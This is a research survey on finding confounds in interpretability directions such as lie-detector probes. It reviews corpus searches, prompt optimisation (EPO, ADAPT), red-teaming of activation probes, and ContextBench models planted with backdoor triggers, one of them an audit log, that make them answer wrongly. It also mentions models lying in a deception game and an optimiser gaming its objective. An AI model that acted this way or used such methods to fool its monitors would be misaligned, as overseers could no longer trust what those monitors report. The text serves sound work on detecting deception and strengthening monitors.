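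Testing a description on new text can also help rule out meaningless directions, but the evidence is mixed. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, descriptions of features from an untrained sparse autoencoder had a median detection accuracy of 0.54, compared with 0.51 for descriptions assigned at random and 0.74 for trained features. These tests covered all levels of activation, which may explain why the untrained features did so badly even though random directions have coherent top activations. However, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), cites a finding that sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. A control is therefore still needed even when the score is good.

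### How much depends on the corpus and the sample?

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much such scores depend on choices that have nothing to do with the feature. They described about 250 features in each of two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and changed one step of the procedure at a time. The corpora were Wikipedia, code from GitHub, and two general collections called the Pile and C4.

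Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean a change, such as using a different corpus, made no difference, and they call anything below 0.5 poor. For the detection test, changing the corpus gave a reliability of 0.15 on Pythia and 0.41 on Apertus. Drawing new examples from the same corpus gave 0.18 and 0.07. Rewording the description gave 0.82 and 0.93, so the test responds to what a description means.

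Some dependence on the corpus is legitimate, because a feature for program code should rarely activate on Wikipedia text. But this doesn't explain why new examples from the same corpus have such a large effect, or why results differ between the Pile and C4, which contain similar text. By one of the paper's four measures, the ten best-described features on the Pile overlapped with the ten best on C4 less than chance would predict.

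Scores averaged over many features were much steadier, but a search for the confounds of one direction can't average over features. The descriptions stayed similar in wording even as their scores varied, so the paper gives more reason to doubt how well a description has been tested than to doubt that a second search would suggest the same one. The paper's features are also inactive on most text, whereas an honesty direction gives every passage a score. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with directions of that kind. Until someone does, it seems wise to run a search several times with fresh samples and at least two corpora.

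A description can also score highly while leaving out a trigger. *DUNE* (2026) reports a score of 0.93 for the description of a neuron in a small Gemma model. The neuron responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose, which a single description can hardly capture. Selected examples in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) suggest that descriptions based on activating text are also often too generic when the real pattern is structural or syntactic. This is a practical problem for a confound search because it is hard to write a test for something like "formal text".

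### A corpus search on emotion directions

The closest published work to a corpus search on a concept direction is *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026). Hollowell built 171 emotion directions in Gemma 2 27B, computing each as the average activation over stories about one emotion minus the average over all the stories. Hollowell then scored 47,274 documents from public collections, including chatbot conversations.

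Emotional passages did score high, but at least 52% of the directions peaked on structural tokens that express no concept. Even in documents that contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. Hollowell had already removed from every direction the main ways activations vary across emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce confounds.

Hollowell cites earlier research in which models gathered the sentiment of a passage at neutral tokens such as punctuation and names. A peak on a comma may therefore reflect the emotion of the whole sentence, so these peaks don't show that half of the directions track punctuation or grammar. In a confound search, the judge should read the surrounding passage before deciding that the target concept is absent.

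Contracted negations, such as "didn't", scored high on some emotion directions, and the Mistral-7B lie detector tested in *is this lie detector really just a lie detector* also fired on negation. Because the two cases involve different models and concepts, negation might raise the score of many directions in many models, not just lie detectors. A control that checks whether random directions also score high on negation could settle this with little effort.

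### What ordinary text leaves out

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have run this kind of search on an honesty or deception direction. Researchers have tested such directions on conversations written or elicited for the purpose, as von Klinski and colleagues did with personas. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports a manual check of different responses to a single prompt. The detector depended mostly on whether the response was true, but partly on spurious correlations. The researchers could construct a response that exploited these correlations, but one example isn't enough to tell how common the problem is.

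A first search would be easy because Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues already scored a set of ordinary chat responses to set their detection threshold. A researcher looking for confounds would read the responses that scored above it.

Web text is a poorer match for a lie detector, because the detector is meant to flag a model's own lies and the model wrote none of the text in a typical corpus. Strictly speaking, no passage contains the target concept, so the judge in the illustration had to look for people lying within the passage instead. A direction might respond to one kind of lie and not the other.

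*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports a mismatch of this kind. The researchers had language models play a game in which a player with a secret role does better by lying about it, and all 38 models lied at least once. They looked at sparse autoencoder features with automatically generated labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "misinformation in news contexts". Most of these features stayed inactive while the model lied, and only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The labels may be accurate for text about deception but useless for detecting when a model is deceptive, or they may be wrong. The researchers call their results preliminary.

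The obvious remedy is to search a corpus of the model's own lies, but these are hard to collect and label. Anthropic reports designing 12 settings that tempt models to deceive, for example by making them contradict facts that they state correctly under neutral prompts. This produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. A review changed about a quarter of the labels, because it is hard to tell deception from confusion. If many errors remain in such a corpus, a search will turn up mislabelled lies alongside real confounds. The corpus will also contain only the kinds of lie that its designers thought to elicit. To find a confound that appears only in other situations, a person or an optimisation procedure has to write text that triggers it.

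## How can text be written by optimisation to activate a direction without its concept?

To write such text by optimisation, a program starts with arbitrary tokens, changes them repeatedly, and keeps the changes that raise the direction's score. The technique comes from work on image models, where researchers call it feature visualisation. An image is a grid of numbers, so a program can calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the score, adjust all the pixels slightly, and repeat.

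Optimising images to activate a direction can reveal confounds directly. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, fitted directions for 148 kinds of object in an image classifier. Images optimised for the car direction contained road and vegetation, and those optimised for the boat direction contained water. To test how much a direction could rely on such backgrounds, they trained a second set of directions to recognise images in which the first set had wrongly detected the object. The second set still detected the object with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first.

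### Why tokens are harder than pixels

A program can't adjust text gradually, as it can a pixel's brightness, because there is nothing between the tokens "dog" and "cat". The model turns each token into a vector, which a program can adjust smoothly, but the adjusted vector usually matches no token. Replacing it with the nearest token's vector can lose the high score. Trying every text is also infeasible, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10⁵⁶ texts of 12 tokens.

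Almost none of those texts are readable, so an optimiser that maximises only the score tends to return gibberish. This makes it hard for a person to tell what activates the direction.

### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson and colleagues addressed both problems in 2024 with Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). It extends Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers developed for attacking language models. For a prompt *t* of *n* tokens, EPO tries to maximise

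*L*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − λ*C*(*t*),

where *f*(*t*) is the score and *C*(*t*) is the mean cross-entropy. Cross-entropy measures how surprising each token is to a language model, given the tokens before it:

*C*(*t*) = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁).

Lower cross-entropy means more fluent text. The weight λ sets how much of the score to give up for fluency. The best λ varies from one direction to another, so EPO uses eight values at once, from 0.1 to 10. In the published experiments, it worked as follows:

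1. The algorithm starts with eight prompts, each made of 12 random tokens.
2. It represents each prompt as a table with a row for every position and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. These entries can vary smoothly, so the algorithm can compute the gradient of *L* with respect to each of them. If *g* is the gradient at one position, replacing token *a* with token *b* should change *L* by about *g*_b − *g*_a.
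3. It makes 32 variants of each prompt. For each variant, it picks a position at random and swaps in one of the 512 tokens with the best gradients there.
4. It runs the model on all 256 variants to get their true scores and cross-entropies, because the gradient is reliable only for small changes and swapping a token is a large one. For each value of λ, it keeps the variant with the highest *L*. The same variant can win for several values.
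5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds it picks a value of λ at random, keeps only the best prompt for that value, and rebuilds the population from it. These restarts help when no single swap can improve a prompt.

A run tests 76,800 variants and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. The resulting prompts range from fluent text with low scores to garbled text with high scores. For one neuron in Pythia-12B, an open language model, they ranged from "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", which scored 2.59 with a cross-entropy of 4.4, to "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent", which scored 6.71 with a cross-entropy of 12.

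### The "example" neuron and random directions

Thompson and colleagues looked most closely at a Pythia neuron that responds to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". EPO also found misspellings such as "exmaple" and "Exsample", and combinations such as "ie for example". Many of these could be found by search only in an enormous corpus. The combinations suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately and adds up the results. At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimised prompts scored 1 to 1.5 points higher than anything comparable in 500 million tokens of ordinary text.

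Only prompts that score above 5 on the neuron are reliably about examples, and many unrelated prompts score up to 5. Optimised text therefore has the same weakness as top activations from a corpus, because it shows what the neuron responds to at the top of its range and may reveal little about the rest.

The results also depend heavily on the random starting prompt. Sixty runs from different starting prompts reached maximum scores between 2.4 and 10.2. A run that reached only 2.4 would probably have missed the neuron's main trigger. Among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5, the best score per run ranged from 0 to 8.6. One failed run is therefore very weak evidence that a direction has no strong triggers.

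A test of EPO on directions in general used 50 random directions at each of seven layers. It compared EPO with 1,024 prompts of random tokens and with a scan of 100 million tokens of text. EPO reached the highest scores when fluency didn't matter. The scan did slightly better when EPO's prompts had to have a cross-entropy below 6, a limit about two standard deviations above the average for ordinary 12-token passages. However, EPO came close after trying only about 1% as many texts, since 100 million tokens make over 8 million separate passages of that length.

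An optimiser can find text that scores far higher on a random direction than random tokens do, even though a random direction doesn't correspond to any concept. An honesty direction is probably partly random too, because it is fitted to a small training set. An optimiser that isn't allowed to use dishonesty will raise the score through that random part.

Optimisation will find some high-scoring text without the concept for almost any direction, so the existence of such text shows little. The text's fluency and whether it would set off the detector matter more. Thompson and colleagues measured scores relative to prompts of random tokens, which doesn't show whether the text would set off the detector. A random-direction control like the one for corpus searches would show this, provided that every direction gets the same number of runs and its own threshold set on ordinary text.

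### Requiring the concept to be absent

Like a corpus search, EPO would mostly find text about the target concept unless something excludes it. Thompson and colleagues had a simple version of this problem when they optimised prompts to make Pythia predict a chosen next word. The optimiser often repeated the word, so they rejected every prompt that contained it. With "dog" banned, the results included "canine not running is shown by 1. >The", which shows that banning a word does not exclude its meaning. For a dishonesty direction, a ban on "lie" would still allow "perjury", as well as stories that show someone lying without using a word for it.

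A confound search needs a measure of meaning instead. One could extend the objective to

*L*(*t*) = *f*(*t*) − λ*C*(*t*) − μ*P*(*t*),

where *P*(*t*) is the estimated probability that the target concept is present and μ is the weight of the penalty. A stricter alternative is a rejection rule, which discards any prompt whose *P*(*t*) exceeds a limit such as 0.1. The invented figures below show the effect of the penalty for a dishonesty direction, with λ = 1 and μ = 5.

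| Prompt | Score | Cross-entropy | *P* | *L* without penalty | *L* with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone lies to an auditor | 9 | 3.5 | 0.95 | 5.5 | 0.75 |
| A bank warns customers about fraud | 7 | 3.8 | 0.05 | 3.2 | 2.95 |
| Garbled tokens | 12 | 9.5 | 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The penalty makes the optimiser choose the fraud warning over the lie. Text of this kind exposes a confound because it activates the direction without the concept.

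No published study appears to have used gradient-guided text search with this penalty to find a direction's confounds, so the combination is a proposal. However, researchers have tested the penalty on images and the rejection rule on text. The nearest work on text, *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026), instead optimises fluent prompts that steer a model away from behaviours such as sycophancy.

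Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, looked for images that lead a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, to report an object that isn't there. They minimised

−log *p*(yes) − log(1 − *p*(object)),

where *p*(yes) is the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether it can see the object, and *p*(object) is a separate object detector's confidence that the object is present. They adjusted the input to an image generator instead of the pixels, which kept the images fairly natural. They then used the results to look up similar real images in a very large collection, and kept those that fooled the model while the detector found no object.

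For one model and 380 kinds of object, this produced 3,895 clusters of misleading real images. A simpler version, in which a language model guessed which scenes might be misleading, produced 1,892. The guesses tended to be obvious associations, such as fireboats for a water cannon. Optimisation started from the same guesses but moved further away from them, and led to pictures of beads that the model labelled as leopards. The researchers suggest this may be because some beads are called "leopard beads", but people would be unlikely to list beads as a confound beforehand.

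Blandfort and Graham (2025), in *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs*, applied the rejection rule to text, using a language model in place of the gradient. Their probe flags high-stakes conversations, meaning those that could lead to significant harm or benefit. It had a mean AUROC of 0.91 on datasets unlike its training data. GPT-5 wrote five conversations in each of 20 rounds and received feedback after every round. A conversation counted as a success only if the probe flagged it and a judge model called it low-stakes. The success rate was 20% in the first round and 88% over the last 10 rounds.

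One pattern was a crisis that the conversation plainly labels as fictional, such as a class exercise in which a treasury and a central bank try to stabilise markets. A similar probe on a smaller model flagged a question about whether it was safe to buy a $0.99 brush set for a drawing app. The brush set's licence mentioned arbitration and statutory damages. Legal wording looks like a confound here, because it often accompanies high stakes but doesn't create them.

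The false positives became rarer when the conversations also had to fit a realistic setting, such as a financial decision or a medical chatbot. On the smaller model, GPT-5's success rate fell from about 68% to 32%. Some of the successes without this restriction may therefore depend on conversations that would rarely occur in practice.

Adding a judge to EPO would be fairly simple. A judge model that answers in words provides no useful gradient, but EPO needs gradients only to propose swaps. The judge can score prompts when EPO selects among them, preferably only the leading candidates, because judging all 76,800 would be slow. The judge should read the text rather than rely on another probe fitted to similar data, because two such probes may share a confound, and the penalty would then steer the search away from the texts it should find. A judge that reads the text still makes mistakes, and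 Blandfort and Graham disagreed with some labels from one.

Optimised text poses the same problem for lie detectors as text from a corpus search, because the model didn't say it. One could optimise only the user's message and score the model's reply, but the reply may change with every swap, and a gradient can't pass through sampled text. Blandfort and Graham expect a similar complication for concepts about the model itself. A compromise would be to optimise part of a scripted conversation, then check whether the model's own replies in similar conversations also score high.

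### ContextBench and planted triggers

EPO's main weakness is that it swaps only one token at a time. The search gets stuck when improving a sentence requires changing two words together and changing either one alone makes it worse. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tried two remedies. In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o reads the current prompts every 50 rounds and proposes new ones. Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting freezes the highest-scoring quarter of the tokens and a random quarter of the others, then has a language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text rewrite the rest.

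The benchmark includes 205 sparse autoencoder features, chosen to vary in how often they are active, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. On the 102 features from Gemma 2 2B, inpainting scored higher than plain EPO on 60% and lower on 37%, while EPO assisted by GPT-4o scored higher on 57% and lower on 38%. Plain EPO beat the strongest examples from a corpus on about 95% of features.

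That last result looks much better for optimisation than Thompson and colleagues' comparison, in which the corpus did slightly better once fluency counted. The targets differ, but the definition of fluency probably matters too. ContextBench accepts any cross-entropy from 3 to 9. At 9, each token is on average as unpredictable as a draw from about 8,000 equally likely tokens, compared with about 400 at the earlier limit of 6. The benchmark shows that optimisation can beat a corpus under a loose fluency limit, but not that it can do so with text people would write.

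Some of the results would be useful in a confound search. For one feature, the top examples from the corpus suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but the optimisers got higher scores with text that named famous people from the past. Another feature's published description misled GPT-4o, and optimisation showed that the feature mostly responded to the number "1".

Another part of the benchmark shows how an optimiser can meet an objective in an unintended way. In one story, a young politician proposes a healthcare plan, and economic experts find it either "rash" or "sound". The optimiser is allowed to rewrite one sentence in the middle to make "rash" the more likely ending. A person might write that the politician ignored expert advice. EPO's sentence instead ended "shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" likely, but as a skin condition.

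Graham and colleagues count this as gaming the objective. In 20 stories they checked by hand, EPO inserted the target word eight times and used a second meaning once. With GPT-4o's help, it inserted the word twice and never used a second meaning. They suggest checking for the target word during the search and discarding any prompt that contains it.

In a confound search, a word's second meaning might be what the researcher wants to find. Suppose golf commentary about a ball's difficult lie scores high on a dishonesty direction. The judge would correctly find no dishonesty in it, and the researcher would learn that the direction responds partly to the word "lie". Banning the word would have hidden this, so it seems better to run the search both with and without the ban.

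Graham and colleagues also tested whether EPO could recover triggers they planted. They trained models to answer science questions incorrectly whenever a password appeared, and EPO searched for text that made the wrong answers more likely. It found the password "flower" in 5.1% of attempts, compared with 2.5% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Neither method found "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". Part of a password has no effect, so a partial match can't guide the search towards the whole. Another model produces a hostile phrase in response to news headlines from after a certain date. EPO's prompts for that model scored 1.1 out of 10 for resembling such headlines, though a few mentioned recent topics such as the war in Ukraine.

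The last planted trigger was a system log indicating that the model was being audited. EPO never found it while optimising for wrong answers. The researchers then trained a probe to recognise the trigger and optimised text to raise the probe's score instead. This text produced the wrong answers nearly 100% of the time. Building the probe required examples of the trigger, so the experiment doesn't show that EPO can find an unknown one. But it suggests that EPO works much better when its target is a score inside the model that rises gradually. A confound search has such a score from the start, but it could still miss a confound that requires several words together if none of them raises the score alone.

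### ADAPT and noisy gradients

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) focuses on how the search starts. It builds its first prompts with beam search, which adds likely next tokens and keeps the most promising results. It then alternates between token swaps guided by gradients and swaps drawn from the model's own predictions. It keeps three groups of prompts separate so that one early success can't take over the whole population.

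ADAPT scored higher than Greedy Coordinate Gradient on 70.4% of 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, and higher than EPO on 78.6%. The comparison does not account for fluency, which puts EPO at a disadvantage. The researchers also note that EPO's population quickly converges on minor variations of one prompt, whereas they ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient from six independent starts. A search for confounds needs varied texts, because ten versions of the same fraud warning reveal only one confound.

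They also found that, among the tokens the gradients favoured, a better rank hardly increased the chance that a swap would help, although the best ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. Runs that began with the same prompt typically ended with scores that differed by about a fifth of the corpus maximum. Many short runs from different natural sentences are therefore better than one long run.

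### Does unnatural text count against a direction?

Much of the text these methods produce is unlike anything a person would write. Suppose a string of garbled tokens scores far above the threshold on a dishonesty direction. One view is that this hardly matters, because the string will never appear in use and so adds nothing to the detector's false positive rate. The high score also does little to distinguish a good direction from a bad one, since optimisers can find text that scores high on random directions too. Graham and colleagues argue for fluent text partly because it is more likely to occur in deployment and more likely to reveal a general pattern.

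Evidence from image models supports this view. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which optimised images were little better than high-scoring natural images at explaining directions, and networks processed the two kinds of image differently. If language models also process garbled text differently, a confound found in garbled text may not exist in ordinary text.

But garbled text isn't necessarily meaningless to a model. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, used two small models to search for garbled versions of short passages. "The stock price", for instance, became something like "baaelkrie@nuier priceungeureau". The passages described invented things, so a model could answer questions about them only by reading the text. Five other models averaged 80% correct on the garbled versions and 98% on the originals. They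 averaged 54% when the researchers merely shuffled the words and inserted symbols.

Garbled text is hard to dismiss or judge because it might contain a lie that the model can read and a person can't. The high score would then be correct, and there would be no confound. A partial safeguard is to have several language models restate the string in plain words before a judge decides whether the target concept is absent.

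Cardoso and colleagues provide another reason not to insist on fluency. They asked three raters how clearly prompts for 60 features showed the pattern each feature responds to. Adding a fluency penalty to Greedy Coordinate Gradient made no significant difference to the ratings. Without the penalty, prompts with higher scores tended to be clearer, with a correlation of 0.645. The raters had already seen an explanation of each feature, though, so fluency may matter more to someone looking for an unlisted confound, who doesn't know what to look for.

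Whether a garbled string counts as evidence against a direction depends on what is claimed about the direction. The string is a counterexample to the claim that a high score always means dishonesty. It also matters if someone might attack the detector, because strings like this could trigger so many false alarms that real ones are missed. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that the detector works on ordinary chat. For that claim, the string is best used as a lead to natural examples, much as Augustin and colleagues used generated images to find real ones. If the string contains fragments of contract language, the researcher can collect real contracts and score them. Contracts that exceed the detector's threshold are false positives, however strange the string was. If neither the contracts nor other natural texts resembling the string score high, the string gives little reason to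 distrust the detector on ordinary text.

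## How do language models propose and test rival explanations?

Fragments of contract language in a garbled string can suggest a confound, but only if someone notices them. A language model can look for such clues by comparing texts that score high on a direction with texts that score low, then suggesting what else might separate the two groups. Most of these suggestions are wrong, so they need to be tested, and the methods differ mainly in how they do this.

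### Proposers and verifiers

In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used one model, the proposer, to suggest how two groups of texts differ and another, the verifier, to check the suggestions. They gave the proposer, GPT-3, five texts from each group and had it complete the sentence "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1". A suggestion based on ten texts may not fit others, so they collected 60 suggestions from different samples. The verifier then checked each suggestion on 400 random pairs of texts, one from each group.

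For a description *s*, let *V*(*s*, *x*₁, *x*₀) be 1 if the verifier agrees that text *x*₁ fits *s* better than *x*₀, and 0 otherwise. The description's score is the average over pairs of

½ (*V*(*s*, *x*₁, *x*₀) − *V*(*s*, *x*₀, *x*₁) + 1).

Asking in both orders cancels any preference for the text that comes first. The result is in effect an AUROC for a description.

The system was tested on 54 datasets whose positive class people had already described. With a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 as the proposer and no verifier, it came close to a human description 7% of the time. Adding the verifier, which checks the suggestions on more text, raised this to 31%. Fine-tuning the proposer then raised it to 61%, and using a larger proposer raised it to 76%.

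The system also found differences that users of the data had missed. For example, researchers had used one dataset to test whether models recognise subjective writing, but it contrasts film reviews with plot summaries. The authors suggest comparing the inputs that trigger a neuron with other inputs, and the same comparison would work for a direction.

A follow-up by Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, gave the proposer a stated goal, such as comparing the side effects of two drugs. It dropped every suggestion that failed a significance test at *p* < 0.001, and held out half of the texts so that people could check the remaining suggestions on unseen data. The proposer made relevant suggestions 31% more often when it was given a goal.

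In the follow-up's synthetic benchmark, two collections might differ in topic and, more obviously, in language. If the goal is to find differences in topic, the answer "is in English" counts as a mistake. A search for unlisted confounds needs that kind of answer, so its goal should name the target concept as the thing to ignore, without hinting at which confounds to expect.

The follow-up's 675 real problems include one that compares lies with honest statements from the board game Diplomacy. Running the system on a deception probe's training data could show what differs between the two classes besides honesty. But the authors warn that the system finds correlations, not causes, and a direction may not have picked up every correlation in its training data.

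### From 625 patterns to ten

*UNMASK* adds a test of whether a trained model actually uses a pattern. Its main application is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence, the premise, implies the second, the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). The search runs as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch. It writes each as a line of Python that returns true or false, such as whether the hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "never". On MNLI this gave 625 patterns.
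2. A program merges patterns with nearly identical descriptions, leaving 395.
3. A second model, Qwen3-32B, compares each expression with its output on real examples, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty ones. This leaves 301.
4. A second merge joins patterns only if their descriptions are similar and they are true of largely the same examples. This leaves 172.
5. A statistical test on 70% of the examples looks for associations between patterns and labels, and the survivors have to pass again on the other 30%.
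6. The program removes patterns that tend to occur together and keeps the ten best by strength of association, frequency and precision.
7. GPT-4o edits examples to remove each pattern, to see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

Step 5 uses Fisher's exact test. For each pattern and label, the program counts how many examples have both, only one, or neither. The test gives the probability of an imbalance at least as large if the pattern and the label were unrelated. Testing 172 patterns against three labels takes 516 tests, so about 26 would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 even if no association were real.

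The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure corrects for this. It sorts the *m* probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which

*p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 *k*/*m*,

and accepts the first *k* associations. Under standard assumptions, this keeps the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted ones to 5% or less.

In step 7, each edit must remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The Python expression checks the removal, and Qwen3-32B checks the label. If an edit fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback. A pattern is confirmed if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with *p* < 0.01. A human reviewer read 100 accepted edits and judged that 94 had kept the label. The whole run cost $9.54 in model fees.

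### Which patterns did the classifiers use?

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger pretraining. These are five of the ten:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change in BERT's probability | Confirmed on BERT | Confirmed on RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sentences share more than two words | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
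| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "was" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 points | No | No |

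Word overlap and negation were already widely known shortcuts on MNLI, so finding them shows that the method works but not that it can find unknown shortcuts. The difference between BERT and RoBERTa is more relevant to directions. Although both models were trained on the same data, their confounds differ, as those of the Mistral-7B and Phi-3 lie detectors did.

The last pattern in the table has the strongest association with its label, but the edits didn't confirm that the classifiers use it. The paper leans towards the view that they don't, but it would be safer to call the pattern untested. Only 27 distinct examples had usable edits, compared with 421 for negation, and by the paper's calculation the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The average effect on BERT was almost as large as negation's.

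The edits confirmed none of the patterns that had enough examples to test in two datasets of film reviews, five in one and eight in the other. The researchers expected this because the patterns were words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which express the sentiment that the classifier should detect. When an edit removed "terrible" but kept the review negative, the classifier still called it negative. The result comes from a single training run of BERT on each dataset, but it suggests how to handle words like "secretly", which will often accompany real lies. If removing the word while keeping the lie leaves the score unchanged, the word isn't a confound.

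A third dataset contains online comments, some of them toxic. Here the edits confirmed all ten patterns on both models. Six of the patterns contained terms for identity groups, and they covered all but two (male and female) of the eight groups that the dataset's creators had labelled by hand. A simpler method based on single-word statistics found only insults.

But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot", which are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic. A person therefore still has to decide whether a confirmed pattern is a confound or part of the target concept. The edits also removed several patterns at once when they occurred together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each.

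The researchers then used the confirmed patterns to repair the classifiers. In the most successful repair on MNLI, a small model that sees only the patterns is trained together with the main classifier. The small model already accounts for what the patterns predict, so training pushes the main classifier less toward learning them. BERT's accuracy rose by up to 12.58 points, to 65.0%, on HANS, a test set designed to expose reliance on word overlap. Guessing would give 50%, so BERT was still unreliable. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained about 4 points.

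On the toxicity data, retraining BERT's last layer on examples balanced by pattern raised accuracy on the lowest-accuracy group from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using groups labelled by hand. The equivalent fix for an honesty direction would be to refit it on examples balanced for each confirmed pattern. As Klein's example shows, this removes the confound only if the confound's direction is perpendicular to the target's.

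### Replacing class labels with scores

The same pipeline could search for a direction's confounds if high and low scores replaced the class labels. After the passages in a corpus search are scored and judged, a researcher would label the remaining ones high if they score above the detector's threshold and low otherwise. The merging and statistics would work as before, but the researcher would measure how each edit changes the score instead of a class probability.

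The invented figures below are for 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring passages, none of which contains a lie.

| Pattern | High-scoring passages | Low-scoring passages | Odds ratio | Fisher's *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A contracted negation, such as "didn't" | 300 | 100 | 3.9 | Below 0.001 |
| The phrase "not legal advice" | 6 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.12 |
| At least one comma | 910 | 900 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

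The legal phrase has the highest odds ratio but fails because only seven passages contain it. This is easier to fix for a direction than for a labelled dataset, because the researcher can search the corpus for a few hundred more passages with the phrase and score them without human labels.

It makes sense to draw the proposer's batches from flagged passages, because *UNMASK* prompts the proposer for patterns that recur within a batch. In the earlier invented example, disclaimers made up 1% of the corpus and about 20% of the flagged passages. A batch of 40 random passages has only about a 6% chance of containing two or more disclaimers, while a batch of 40 flagged passages will contain about eight. It also makes sense not to tell the proposer what the passages have in common or what the direction is meant to detect. A proposer told that the target is dishonesty may just list things that people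 associate with lying.

### Confounds that do not fit a surface rule

*UNMASK*'s expressions can't capture topic, style or meaning. This is a serious limitation for lie detectors, because many of their known confounds are of this kind, including fiction and obeying an instruction. A rule could look for the word "fictional", but most fiction doesn't contain it.

A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. *UNMASK* applied its first stages to RewardBench2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses, and found patterns such as length, formatting and apologetic refusals in most parts of it. In one part, none of 95 candidates survived, and it was unclear whether there were no patterns to find or whether the rules couldn't express them.

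An alternative is to have a language model answer a question about each passage, such as whether its narrator is a fictional character. Zhong and colleagues' verifier works this way, and this approach is prone to the same mistakes. On simple patterns that a program can detect exactly, Qwen3-32B agreed with the program 93.9% of the time, but agreement fell to 84.8% for patterns that combine conditions. Random mistakes only weaken a real association, but systematic mistakes can create a false one, for example if a model calls passages evasive because they resemble lies.

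*RewardExplainer* (2026) shows that plain-language explanations can cover features that would be very hard to write as a line of Python, such as polished language. It explains the scores of reward models, which rate responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. A reward is a single number with unknown causes, much like a projection onto a direction. From 50 pairs of responses, the method generated explanations, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and arrived at six suspected biases, including redundant elaboration, polished or prestigious language, and quantified uncertainty.

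Training three reward models on data based on such biases improved their performance on two bias benchmarks and largely preserved their general ability. The improvement is indirect evidence that the explanations identified real biases.

### Writing texts that test an explanation

A proposer can also write new texts to test its explanation, instead of searching a corpus for them. Feedback helps, as it did when Blandfort and Graham's language model wrote false positives with recognisable themes. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested features that are more active on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They first inserted a few of each feature's strongest tokens, which might include "wait", into text without reasoning. This activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

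For features that passed this test, a language model suggested what else they might detect and wrote texts that fitted the suggestion but contained no reasoning. These texts also activated the features. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, no feature met all of the study's criteria for tracking reasoning.

The result may be less discouraging for honesty directions. Sparse autoencoders are trained with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. In the paper's simplified mathematical model, this penalty favours a fixed cue, such as a recurring word, over a signal that takes many forms. Computing a difference of means involves no such penalty. The criteria were also strict. As with optimised text, a fair test would repeat the search on random directions.

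### Agents that revise their explanations

An agent is a language model that chooses experiments, runs them and decides what to do next. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that explains sparse autoencoder features. The agent starts with several competing explanations. For each, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, including borderline and adversarial cases. It ranks the explanations on seven measures, looks at where the best one does poorly, and revises it.

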